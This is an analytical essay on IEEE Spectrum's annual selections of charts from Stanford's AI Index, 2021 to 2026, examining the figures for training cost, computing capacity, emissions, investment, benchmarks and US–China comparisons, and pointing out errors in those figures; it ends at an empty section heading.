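# IEEE Spectrum's yearly charts from the Stanford AI Index, 2021 to 2026

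## The AI Index and how Spectrum chooses its charts

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly report of data on artificial intelligence (AI). The report is several hundred pages long and covers research, computing, investment, test scores, laws, misuse and public opinion. Few people read all of it, and many more see it through short selections of its charts, such as the one that IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, has published every spring since 2021.

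The first AI Index came out in 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes a panel every few years to assess the field and its effects on society. The Index was meant to supplement the panels' essays with numbers. Gray (2017), in *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence*, presented it on the World Economic Forum's website as a response to a field moving too fast for even experts to keep up. The Index's founders argued similarly that people need data to debate AI or make policy about it in an informed way.

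HAI, which opened in 2019, later took over the project. The 2026 report is the ninth edition, according to United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. There are nine editions in ten years because none is dated 2020. The first three appeared late in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the fourth in March 2021. Each edition mostly reports data from the year before.

The report grew from five chapters in 2022, according to AIhub's *2022 artificial intelligence index report published* (2022), to nine in 2024. NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024) lists the nine as research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science and medicine, education, policy and governance, diversity, and public opinion. The largest increase in length recorded in the Spectrum articles came in 2023, when the report went from 190 pages to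 302. Tekla Perry, who wrote that year's article, attributed the growth to the generative AI boom and a greater effort to gather data on ethics.

A steering committee of academics and people from industry oversees the AI Index. Its co-directors have included Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, Jack Clark, and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California. United Nations University calls the report independent, and it is independent of any one company or government. But Clark was a co-director while the Index compared models from companies including Anthropic, which he co-founded. That is a reason to check where each figure comes from, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

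### Where the numbers come from

Most of the AI Index's data come from outside Stanford. Maslej (2024), the report's editor-in-chief, named LinkedIn, Quid and McKinsey among its partners. Quid, a data company, tracks investment in AI firms. McKinsey, the consultancy, surveys businesses on whether and how they use AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a list of notable models (those it judges influential or important) and estimates the computing used to train them. The polling firm Ipsos asks people in many countries what they think of AI. Counts of industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, and data on doctoral graduates come from a yearly survey by the Computing Research Association.

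Usually, a supplier collects the data for a Spectrum chart, Stanford's team redraws it, and a journalist selects and explains it. The published chart keeps the supplier's definitions and any gaps in the data. For example, the survey of doctoral graduates covers only North American universities, so a chart of "AI PhDs" leaves out China and Europe.

Spectrum's charts also inherit the Index's delays. In *10 Graphs That Sum Up the State of AI in 2023* (April 2023), Perry used 2021 figures for the jobs of new PhDs because no later ones existed. Another of her charts drew on a database of AI misuse that ran about a year behind to allow time for vetting reports. An engineer who reads a Spectrum article in April therefore sees the field as it was at least four months earlier, and in some charts more than a year earlier.

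Stanford's team also collects some data itself. Perrault told Perry that the team was increasing this work and had plenty of ideas for more, but that funding limited it. The team produced a timeline of the most significant technical developments of 2022, which Perry included among her ten charts. Unlike the other charts, it shows the committee's selections rather than measurements. The team also estimated how much the US government spends on AI research. It tried several ways of counting and got roughly similar answers, which is some reassurance, but it could not gather comparable data for other countries.

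### The six articles

Spectrum is the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional association for engineers and computer scientists. The magazine's readers are mainly IEEE members, along with other people who work in or follow technology.

| Date | Author | Title | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2021 | Eliza Strickland | *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021* | 15 |
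| 17 March 2022 | Eliza Strickland | *12 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2022* | 12 |
| 8 April 2023 | Tekla Perry | *10 Graphs That Sum Up the State of AI in 2023* | 10 |
| 15 April 2024 | Eliza Strickland | *15 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2024* | 15 |
| April 2025 | Eliza Strickland | *12 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2025* | 12 |
| April 2026 | Matthew S. Smith | *Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2026* | 12 |

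Strickland, the magazine's AI editor, chooses the charts using her experience and her judgement of what is important and what will interest engineers. She doesn't score the charts or set a quota for each chapter. In *12 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2022* (March 2022), she wrote that she had read every page and picked out the charts that "capture the state of play". At the end of 2025, she described the yearly job as going through a sprawling report for the data that matter most to understanding AI's progress.

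The writers then add comments, which can go beyond the data. In the 2022 article, Stanford's figures showed the number of newly funded AI companies falling from 1,051 in 2019 to 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021, while investment in the field rose steeply. Strickland wrote that this was a great time to join an AI startup but maybe not to found one, advice that NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, quoted in its summary. That is a fair reading of the chart, but the figures could also mean that investors were putting large sums into a few companies, which need not make the next founder's chances worse.

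The writer usually also interviews one of the committee's co-directors. These interviews are useful mostly for raising doubts that are seldom visible in the charts. For instance, Perry reported that industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three, although universities had led until 2014. Perrault raised a question that the data could not settle: whether universities would get the resources to build large models of their own, or would have to "tinker with models from the outside".

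In 2022, Strickland noted that many of the trends from her 2021 article still held. The number of publications kept growing, the AI job market was still global, and companies still recognised more risks from AI than they acted on. She referred readers to the earlier article instead of repeating the charts. When a chart disappears from the series, the trend it showed may therefore have continued unchanged.

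### Spectrum's choice beside Stanford's

Stanford HAI also publishes its own short lists of charts, which can be compared with the magazine's. For 2023, HAI published 14 charts and Perry published ten. Both lists had a chart on investment. Stanford HAI (2023) also included charts on the spread of industrial robots in China and on US job postings that ask for AI skills, neither of which Perry used. California had 142,154 of those postings in 2022, more than Texas (66,624) and New York (43,899) combined. Perry opened with the cost and carbon emissions of training large models, and ended with two charts of surveys, one of the public and one of researchers who work on language.

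The missing job postings may not mean much, since Strickland had covered the AI job market in 2021 and Perry included a chart on where new PhDs go to work. The absence of robots is harder to explain, because the readers are engineers. Perhaps Perry thought factory robots were too far from the language models that everyone was talking about that spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

In 2024 the two selections came out on the same day. By then HAI was writing headings much like a magazine's, and its list, *AI Index: State of AI in 13 Charts* (2024), included "Prices Skyrocket" and "Move Over, Human". It compared the performance of open models, which anyone can download, with that of closed ones, and Strickland's 15 charts made the same comparison. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed its clients to her article in *The State of AI in 2024 in 15 Graphs*. The firm first highlighted that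 closed models beat open ones on many common benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), then noted a worldwide trend toward restrictive legislation.

For 2025 Stanford chose ten charts and Strickland twelve. Both lists cover the falling price of using a model, the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, company investment, new laws in the US states, and public opinion. Only Stanford included charts on small models catching up with much larger ones and on AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Only Strickland included charts on the carbon emissions of training, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, and on websites that block programs from gathering text for training. Stanford's extra charts show what AI had become able to do, while Strickland's show its environmental impact, where it still failed, and what it might run short of. This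 is the clearest difference in taste between the two, although a few charts from a single year are weak evidence of a consistent editorial preference.

Stanford also gives journalists a theme with each edition. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) presented that year's data as evidence of a widening gap between AI's progress and people's ability to measure and manage it. Smith's selection for Spectrum also included charts on factory robots and programmers' open-source projects, which have little to do with that theme.

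### From PhD graduates to robots

In 2021, several of Strickland's charts showed where new AI PhDs found jobs, how many were women, and what their ethnic backgrounds were. The 2021 edition reported that 65 percent of new North American AI PhDs went into industry in 2019, up from 44 percent in 2010. Women made up less than 18 percent of AI PhD graduates on average over the previous decade. Among new graduates who were US residents, 45 percent were white, 3.2 percent Hispanic and 2.4 percent African American.

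Strickland returned to diversity in 2022. The share of women among new PhDs in AI and computer science had changed by only a few points in ten years, and the results for ethnic minorities were no better. According to NAB Amplify's summary, she said the field needed to start addressing the problem long before people reach a doctoral program. This is a sensible inference, since a chart of PhD graduates counts only the people who finished and doesn't show at what stage the others left.

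The chart on jobs returned in Perry's 2023 article. By then, 65.4 percent of new AI PhDs were going into industry and 28.2 percent into academia. The two shares had been nearly equal in 2011. Perry described the split as growing steadily, but her industry figure is almost the same as the 2019 figure in the 2021 edition, so most of the move into industry had already happened by the time Spectrum first charted it.

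Spectrum's choice of charts depends first on what data Stanford collects. The 2024 edition of the AI Index had a chapter on diversity, but the 2025 edition did not, so from then on an editor looking through the report would have found far fewer charts on the subject.

By 2026 the new subjects were robots and code. Smith's article included a chart showing that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times as many as the 34,200 installed in the United States. HAI had already put China's robots on its own list in 2023, and Maslej wrote in 2024 that China was installing more of them than the rest of the world combined. According to AIhub's summary of the 2022 edition, the median price of a robotic arm fell from $42,000 in 2017 to $22,600 in 2021. The number of robots installed is a better measure of manufacturing than of AI, because many industrial robots weld or lift along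 a fixed path and use little or no machine learning.

Smith's chart of AI projects on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, has a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million projects, but starting one takes minutes, and the total includes a great many that nobody uses. Stanford's second measure is better because it counts the stars that users give to bookmark projects they like, and includes only projects with more than ten stars. Projects based in the United States lead, with 30 million stars. But a star records interest at one moment, and a library that thousands of programs depend on may have fewer stars than a popular demonstration.

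Smith also included a chart on how well AI models read clocks, an unlikely subject for a chart in 2021. The shift from graduates to robots and clocks surely reflects, in part, the field's move from university departments into products, but it also partly reflects a change of writer, since Strickland chose the charts in 2021 and Smith chose them in 2026. The six articles alone are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

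## Charts of cost, computing power, carbon and investment

Strickland's *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021* showed that training an AI model was getting faster. Its chart headed "Faster Training = Better AI" gave results from MLPerf, a contest in which companies train the same model on the same data and compare times. In one event, the model trains on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, until it can label them with a set accuracy. The best time had fallen nearly eightfold, from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds. Faster training lets researchers test more ideas in a day.

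Shorter training times don't show that training was getting cheaper, because MLPerf entrants choose how many chips to use. A company that finishes in an eighth of the time on eight times as many chips pays for about the same amount of computing. Perry began the 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum with the heading "Large language models don't come cheap", and wrote that the price of training had risen dramatically along with the models' power.

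### Estimating the cost of training

Companies rarely publish what they spend on training. The AI Index published its first estimates in 2023 and brought in Epoch AI a year later to improve them. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), Epoch's researchers search papers, press releases and technical reports for the type and number of chips a company used, how long the training took, and the utilisation rate (the share of the chips' top speed that the training achieved). They then price the computing at cloud rental rates.

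If the length of the training is public, the cost is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran and the hourly rental price of each chip. A hypothetical run using 10,000 chips for 100 days at $3 an hour each would cost $72 million. If the length is secret, a researcher can work it out by dividing the total number of arithmetic operations by the number of chips and the speed each one achieved. Assuming a utilisation of 40 percent when the true figure was 30 percent makes the cost estimate a quarter too low. For some models the number of operations is secret too. Epoch then estimates it from the model's design and the amount of training data or, failing that, by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computing is known.

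The 2024 estimates are $930 for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design almost all language models now use, $4.3 million for GPT-3, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) raises the estimates for GPT-4 to $79 million and Gemini Ultra to $192 million, but lowers the Transformer's to $670. Stanford adjusts the figures for inflation, which may explain the increases, but it can't explain the decrease.

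These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the method. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by More than 4,300% Since 2020* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $41 million to $78 million and Gemini at $30 million to $191 million. The top of each range matches the AI Index's figure, which is based on rental prices. The bottom probably reflects what the computing costs a company that owns its chips. Gemini cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 at the top of the ranges but less at the bottom, which a chart with one bar per model can't show.

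The estimates also leave out the many trial runs before the final one and staff pay, which according to the same article makes up 29 to 49 percent of the full cost. That may be why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-4's cost at more than $100 million. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for its V3 model, critics reasonably objected that the figure omitted salaries and research, though the Index's estimate for GPT-4 omits them too.

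In the 2025 edition, the most expensive model is still Gemini, from 2023. The most expensive from 2024 are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at $170 million, and xAI's Grok-2, at $107 million. The lower 2024 figures probably reflect missing data on the most expensive models rather than a levelling off of costs. Epoch could estimate costs for only a few 2024 models, including Llama, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

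The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training cost. Stanford HAI found that by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate a company's total spending, but they can't split it into a cost per model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

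### The price of using a model

Strickland's 2025 article also charted the falling cost of inference, which is the price of using a finished model, usually given per million tokens (pieces of words). To measure it fairly, the Index and Epoch tracked the price of a fixed level of performance. The first level was the score of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on MMLU, a popular benchmark. That performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024 it cost $0.07 with Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, a small Google model, a 286-fold fall. The second level was a score above 50 percent on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Its price fell 125-fold in seven months, from $15 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December.

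Stanford HAI wrote in its own report that the first fall took about a year and a half, but it took 23 months. This mistake more than doubles the apparent pace, from about 19-fold a year to 43-fold. The second fall is even harder to turn into a yearly rate. If its pace continued for a full year, the fall would be almost 4,000-fold, far outside Epoch's own estimate of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task.

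Training costs rose for the newest models while inference costs fell for a fixed level of quality, so the two trends don't conflict. By late 2024, an engineer could use a model of 2022 quality for almost nothing, but OpenAI's o1, among the best models available in February 2025, cost $60 per million tokens of output. The inference figures are prices charged to customers, so they can't show how much of the fall came from cheaper computing and how much from companies accepting lower profits.

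### World computing capacity

Smith's 2026 article included a chart of the world's total AI computing capacity. This is easier to estimate than the cost of one model, because chip companies report their sales to investors even when their customers don't disclose details of training. Epoch uses revenue figures, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and expresses capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors. The total was above 15 million when Epoch released the data in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The AI Index, published that spring, puts the total at 17.1 million at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's chips providing over 60 percent.

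Smith wrote that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and 30-fold since 2021. These figures are inconsistent, because at 3.3 times a year capacity would grow 119-fold in the four years from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025. Epoch's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, but even 2.7 would mean 53-fold growth over four years, still more than 30-fold.

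The increase from the end of 2022 is 36-fold, so the 30-fold figure may have the wrong starting year. Stanford's chart begins in the first quarter of 2022, and the Stanford report's section on computing has no data for 2021 and no 30-fold rise, so the error appears to be Spectrum's.

Stanford's growth rate and chart also look inconsistent, because they measure different things. The total in the chart rises from 0.28 million at the end of 2022 to 17.07 million three years later, which is 61-fold, or 3.9 times a year. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch fitted its trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, while the chart adds the quarters up. The chart's total starts near zero, apparently because it leaves out chips sold before 2022, and it includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Both make the total seem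 to grow faster than the industry did.

The average of 3.3 also combines two periods with different growth rates. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by Epoch AI's latest estimate they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. New capacity now doubles every nine months, rather than every seven as the average implies, so an engineer who planned around the 2026 chart would have overestimated growth.

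World capacity is also a poor substitute for the cost of a model because most of the chips probably don't belong to the companies that build the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, a tenth of the total in Stanford's chart. Capacity could therefore grow a lot without anyone training a larger model.

### Carbon and energy

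Perry's second chart in 2023 showed the carbon emissions from training four language models. Even the most efficient, BLOOM, emitted more than an average American does in a year. The 2024 edition listed Meta's Llama 2 at 291 tons, which Tech Brew (2024) reported as 16 times an American's yearly emissions. Estimates for the largest models have since risen much further.

| Model | Year | Estimated training emissions (tons of CO₂ equivalent) |
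|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 597 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 59,200 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

The AI Index uses a developer's own emissions figure if there is one. Otherwise, its team estimates emissions by entering the chip type, training hours, cloud provider and region into an online calculator. The region matters because a chip running on coal power causes far more emissions than the same chip running on hydropower. The team found the calculator's results largely consistent with emissions that developers had reported. This is good evidence for the method, but it can't confirm the inputs for a company that reports nothing.

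The emissions of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are the hardest to estimate. Perrault warned in Smith's article that the inputs behind Stanford's estimate of 72,816 tons were uncertain, and Smith also reported an Epoch AI estimate of about 140,000 tons, nearly twice as much. The estimates are so far apart that giving five digits is misleading, and "somewhere around 100,000 tons" would be a fairer summary. The ranking is more certain, since Grok 4 emitted about eight times as much as Llama 3.1 by Stanford's figure and about 16 times as much by Epoch's.

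Grok 4's emissions of 72,816 tons are more than the lifetime emissions of 1,100 average cars, at 63 tons each, or about what 4,000 Americans emit in a year. Stanford's report compares them with the lifetime emissions of just one car, which is oddly weak. DeepSeek V3 emitted about as much as GPT-3 had four years earlier, so better models don't always cause more emissions.

Smith also covered the energy that models use to answer a prompt, but he gave the figures in watts, about 23 for DeepSeek's V3.2 models and about 5 for Claude 4 Opus. Watts measure the rate of energy use, while the amount used for an answer needs a unit such as the watt-hour. Stanford's report uses watt-hours throughout, so the error is Spectrum's. The error matters because a machine that drew 23 watts for a 30-second answer would use about 0.2 watt-hours, less than a hundredth of Stanford's estimate.

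The figures come from a study by Jegham and colleagues and are for a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with an answer of the same length. Stanford's chart shows only the 15 most energy-hungry models of the year. Claude 4 Opus is near the bottom of that chart, but many models not shown use less energy. GPT-4o, for example, needs about 1.2 watt-hours for a prompt of similar length.

Stanford made a larger mistake with units a page later. In the text of the 2026 edition, it gives GPT-4o's yearly water use as 1.3 to 1.6 kilolitres and states that the upper figure exceeds the drinking water needs of 12 million people. The chart beside the text shows 1.3 to 1.6 million kilolitres, which is the only range that makes sense.

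### Investment

The totals for corporate investment in AI in Spectrum's articles rise from $68 billion for 2020 to $189.6 billion for 2022, $253 billion for 2024 and $581 billion for 2025. In these totals, Quid counts mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, public share offerings, and private investment such as venture capital. Private investment is often less than half of the total.

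Perry's article confused total investment with private investment. She wrote that "private AI investment" had fallen by about a third in 2022, to $189.6 billion. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI puts private investment for that year at $113 billion, even after revising the total upwards. The size of the fall also suggests that Perry's figure was the total, which dropped by 30 percent in the revised data, while private investment dropped by 22 percent. Perrault spoke to Perry about private investment in start-ups, which may explain the mistake.

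Stanford's own website made a similar mistake in 2021. The image description on the chart for 2020 refers to private investment, but the text below it explains that the $67.9 billion is a total, made up mostly of mergers and acquisitions. The difference is important to engineers because venture capital gives a young company money to hire people and buy computing, whereas an acquisition mostly pays the previous owners.

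Even with the right label, the figures from different articles can't be joined into one series, because Quid and Stanford revise earlier years.

| Year of investment | Figure in Spectrum's articles ($ billion) | Figure in the 2026 edition ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68 | 221.87 |
| 2022 | 189.6 | 253.25 |
| 2024 | 253 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | 581 | 581.69 |

It is safer to take every year's investment total from the latest edition than from the articles, because Stanford has revised the earlier totals. The articles' figures show investment growing more than eightfold between 2020 and 2025, while the 2026 edition shows it growing 2.6-fold. The articles' figures also show a rise of a third between 2022 and 2024, but the revised totals for those two years are almost identical. The total for 2020 has more than tripled since Stanford first published it. Deals that came to light late are unlikely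 to explain such a large increase, so Quid has probably widened its definition of an AI company, though the 2026 chapter doesn't discuss the change.

That edition shows a much more uneven history of investment than the articles do. Investment peaked at $361 billion in 2021, fell to $201 billion in 2023, recovered in 2024 and then more than doubled. Despite the overall decline, private funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly ninefold in 2023, to $25.2 billion by the count made at the time.

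Much of the money in 2025 went into a few very large deals. There were 28 private investments of more than $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round. Small firms got funding too, as the number of newly funded companies rose by 71 percent. But the total depends heavily on the decisions of a few investors, so it could fall as quickly as it rose.

In this group of charts, Smith's article also wrongly gives the United States about $344 billion of private investment in 2025, which is Stanford's figure for the whole world. The American share was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because Quid's data leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

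Quid's four categories also leave out what companies spend on their own data centres. When Google builds one, it isn't buying a stake in a company, so the total doesn't include the money. Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year. That figure is more useful than any of the investment totals in the six articles for an engineer who wants to know how much is being spent on chips, buildings and power supplies.

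## Benchmark charts and what readers took from them

In 2021, Strickland showed AI advancing quickly with text but failing at everyday tasks in video. For text, she used SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), in which a system answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. AI systems took 25 months to reach human level on the first version, SQuAD 1.1. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer, which a system had to identify as unanswerable, yet AI systems reached human level on it in only ten months. Video systems failed to recognise people drinking coffee in ActivityNet, a collection of clips labelled by activity. Both results come from Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report Chapter 2* (2021).

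A year later, vision was again the weak spot. NAB Amplify reported Strickland's view that computer vision systems could identify things very well but were poor at reasoning about them. Stanford's report suggested that large improvements might need new techniques. The plateau didn't last, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, 0.4 points below the best human expert. Stanford may still have been right about the need for new techniques, since the models that ended the plateau were general ones trained on text and images together.

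None of the ten charts in Perry's article in IEEE Spectrum (2023) showed benchmark scores. She instead used Stanford's timeline of breakthroughs, under a heading that called 2022 a great year for AI breakthroughs. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023) was more reserved, reporting that yearly gains on many benchmarks were marginal and that benchmarks were saturating faster. Small gains can mean that AI has stalled or that a test has no room left for higher scores, and a chart of scores looks much the same in both cases.

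Stanford responded by replacing the tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), the team left out several of the previous year's benchmarks because AI had saturated them. This is sensible, but AI still does badly on the new tests, so each spring's charts can give yearly readers the impression that AI has a long way to go, even when it has just saturated the previous set.

### How long a benchmark lasts

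Two later benchmarks outlasted SQuAD 2.0, so the trend suggested by the two SQuAD results, with AI passing each new test faster than the last, did not continue. Researchers introduced both MMMU and GPQA, the hard science questions, in 2023. About a year later, in late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent on GPQA's most difficult set, passing the experts' 81.2 percent. On MMMU, the best model was still just short of the best expert more than two years after the test appeared. AI kept improving, but test writers also made the tests much harder.

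The meaning of "human level" also varies by benchmark. GPQA's figure is for a group of expert validators, and MMMU's is for the single best expert. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding very long texts, Stanford HAI reports 53.7 percent for human experts and 57.7 percent for the best model. The experts had 15 minutes per question, so the comparison depends heavily on the time limit.

In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford puts many benchmarks on one chart by showing each year's best score as a percentage of the human score. Beside the chart, it reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from about 60 percent in 2024 to close to 100 percent in 2025. Later in the chapter, it reports that the leading model solves 76.8 percent of the problems. The first figure appears to be relative to human performance and the second is a plain score, though the two may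 also come from different test set-ups. Readers could easily mistake "close to 100 percent" for the share of bugs that AI could fix, and so greatly overestimate its ability.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025, AI had saturated many of the benchmarks that Stanford followed. Stanford HAI listed MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) among them in that year's edition. Strickland chose a chart of a test that AI still failed, Humanity's Last Exam. It consists of very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers that a computer can grade. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.8 percent.

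The 2026 edition gives a best score of 38.3 percent for 2025. Smith wrote that newer models had already passed 50 percent, so the chart was more than 11 points behind when he published it. Seven months later, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is nearly twice the score in Stanford's chart, though some of the increase may come from the model's access to tools.

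Smith's added sentence was therefore more useful to readers than the chart. The benchmarks on which AI does worst attract the most interest, but their charts go out of date fastest because there is so much room for improvement. A chart of a saturated benchmark stays accurate for years, but readers learn little from it. In early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scored within about four points of each other.

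Some charts are out of date because nobody has entered the newest models. The 2026 edition reports that no model had reached the human score of 74.4 percent on Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from an educational video. A small model has the best score, 66 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored almost as high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro aren't on the chart, so the gap between people and AI was probably smaller than the chart shows, and may already have closed.

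### Clocks, jobs and doctors

Spectrum balanced the rising scores with examples of what AI couldn't do. Smith's example was reading a clock. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 analogue clock designs, and people read the time correctly about 90 percent of the time. In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9 percent, though that month it had the top rating on the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. When people made a mistake, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models.

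Stanford HAI describes research into why models misread clocks, in which Fu and colleagues trained a model further on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The model improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When it confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. Training on more pictures of clocks might therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

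But this example also goes out of date. On the same chart, GPT-5.2 High scored 15 percent, less than a third of GPT-5.4 High's score. An engineer who remembers from Smith's article that AI can't tell the time should check again before relying on that claim. The more lasting lesson is that a model's rank on one test can be a very poor guide to its rank on another.

More broadly, Perrault told the magazine that a benchmark score is little help in judging whether a system is fit for a particular job. Stanford's chapter gives several reasons to agree. It treats company-reported scores as accurate, although independent testers have sometimes found lower ones. The test questions may have been in the models' training data, and some of the questions are faulty.

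The best-known figure for faulty questions is Stanford's statement that 42 percent of the questions in GSM8K are invalid, but its chart labels the measure "Precision@50". That term normally means the share of bad questions among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If it means that here, 42 percent measures how well the method works, and the share of bad questions in the whole benchmark could be much lower.

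Strickland's 2025 article included a more direct test of usefulness, a randomised trial of GPT-4 as an aid to diagnosis. Goh and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2024. They recruited 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

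GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, but giving it to doctors made little difference. They may not have known how to question it, or may have trusted their own first diagnosis more. The trial was small, and its results are consistent with anything from a four-point harm to an eight-point benefit, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was no help.

AI has since become much better at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, which is closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished case summary. Microsoft reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with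 36 percent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

This comparison is between AI and doctors, whereas the 2024 trial measured what happened when doctors used AI. A hospital that plans to give its doctors an AI assistant still needs evidence like the trial's. Stanford's 2026 chapter describes growing support for tests in which people and AI solve tasks together.

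### The United States and China

Strickland began the 2025 article with national counts of notable models. The article called this a straightforward way to see "who's putting out models that matter", in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *12 Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2025*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. Smith's article the next year reported 50 for the United States and 30 for China.

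In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that the number of new models fell in every major region in 2025, although comparing the two articles suggests that American output rose by a quarter and Chinese output doubled. According to a footnote, counts from different editions don't match because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. R&D World quoted the 2025 edition's worldwide total for 2024 as 61, and a year later that total was 98.

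| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models worldwide, 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| Notable models worldwide, 2025 | – | 95 |
| US lead over China on the Arena, February 2025 | 1.70% | 0.4% |
| US lead over China on the Arena, March 2026 | – | 2.7% |

The 2025 total will probably grow as well. Every model on the list also counts equally, whether it is a company's flagship or a smaller release. OpenAI had 19 of the 95 models in 2025, so one company's release habits can noticeably change a country's total.

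Strickland's other chart on the two countries compared their best chatbots. The American lead on the Arena had shrunk from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. In the 2026 edition, the lead for that same month is only 0.4 percent, or five Arena points, with OpenAI's o1 ahead of China's DeepSeek-R1. By March 2026 the lead was 2.7 percent, or 39 Arena points. That is an increase of 1 percentage point from the earlier edition's figure for February 2025, or 2.3 percentage points from the 2026 edition's figure.

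Percentages are a poor way to express these gaps because the Arena uses a version of the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings has meaning. Leaving ties aside, the higher-rated model's expected share of votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its lead in points. A 39-point lead gives it about 56 percent of votes, and a five-point lead just under 51 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those shares unchanged but cut the 2.7 percent lead to 1.6 percent. By the same formula, the best Chinese model was already winning about 35 percent of votes against the leader in January 2024, when the lead was 9.26 percent.

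The gap also narrowed on other tests. During 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval. But both benchmarks were saturated by then, and saturated benchmarks can hide real differences. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on the harder MMLU-Pro. On MMMU, where there was more room for improvement, the American lead fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1. Chinese models caught up a great deal in 2024, but the phrase "near parity" in Stanford's summary was too strong for MMMU.

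### Evidence of influence on engineers

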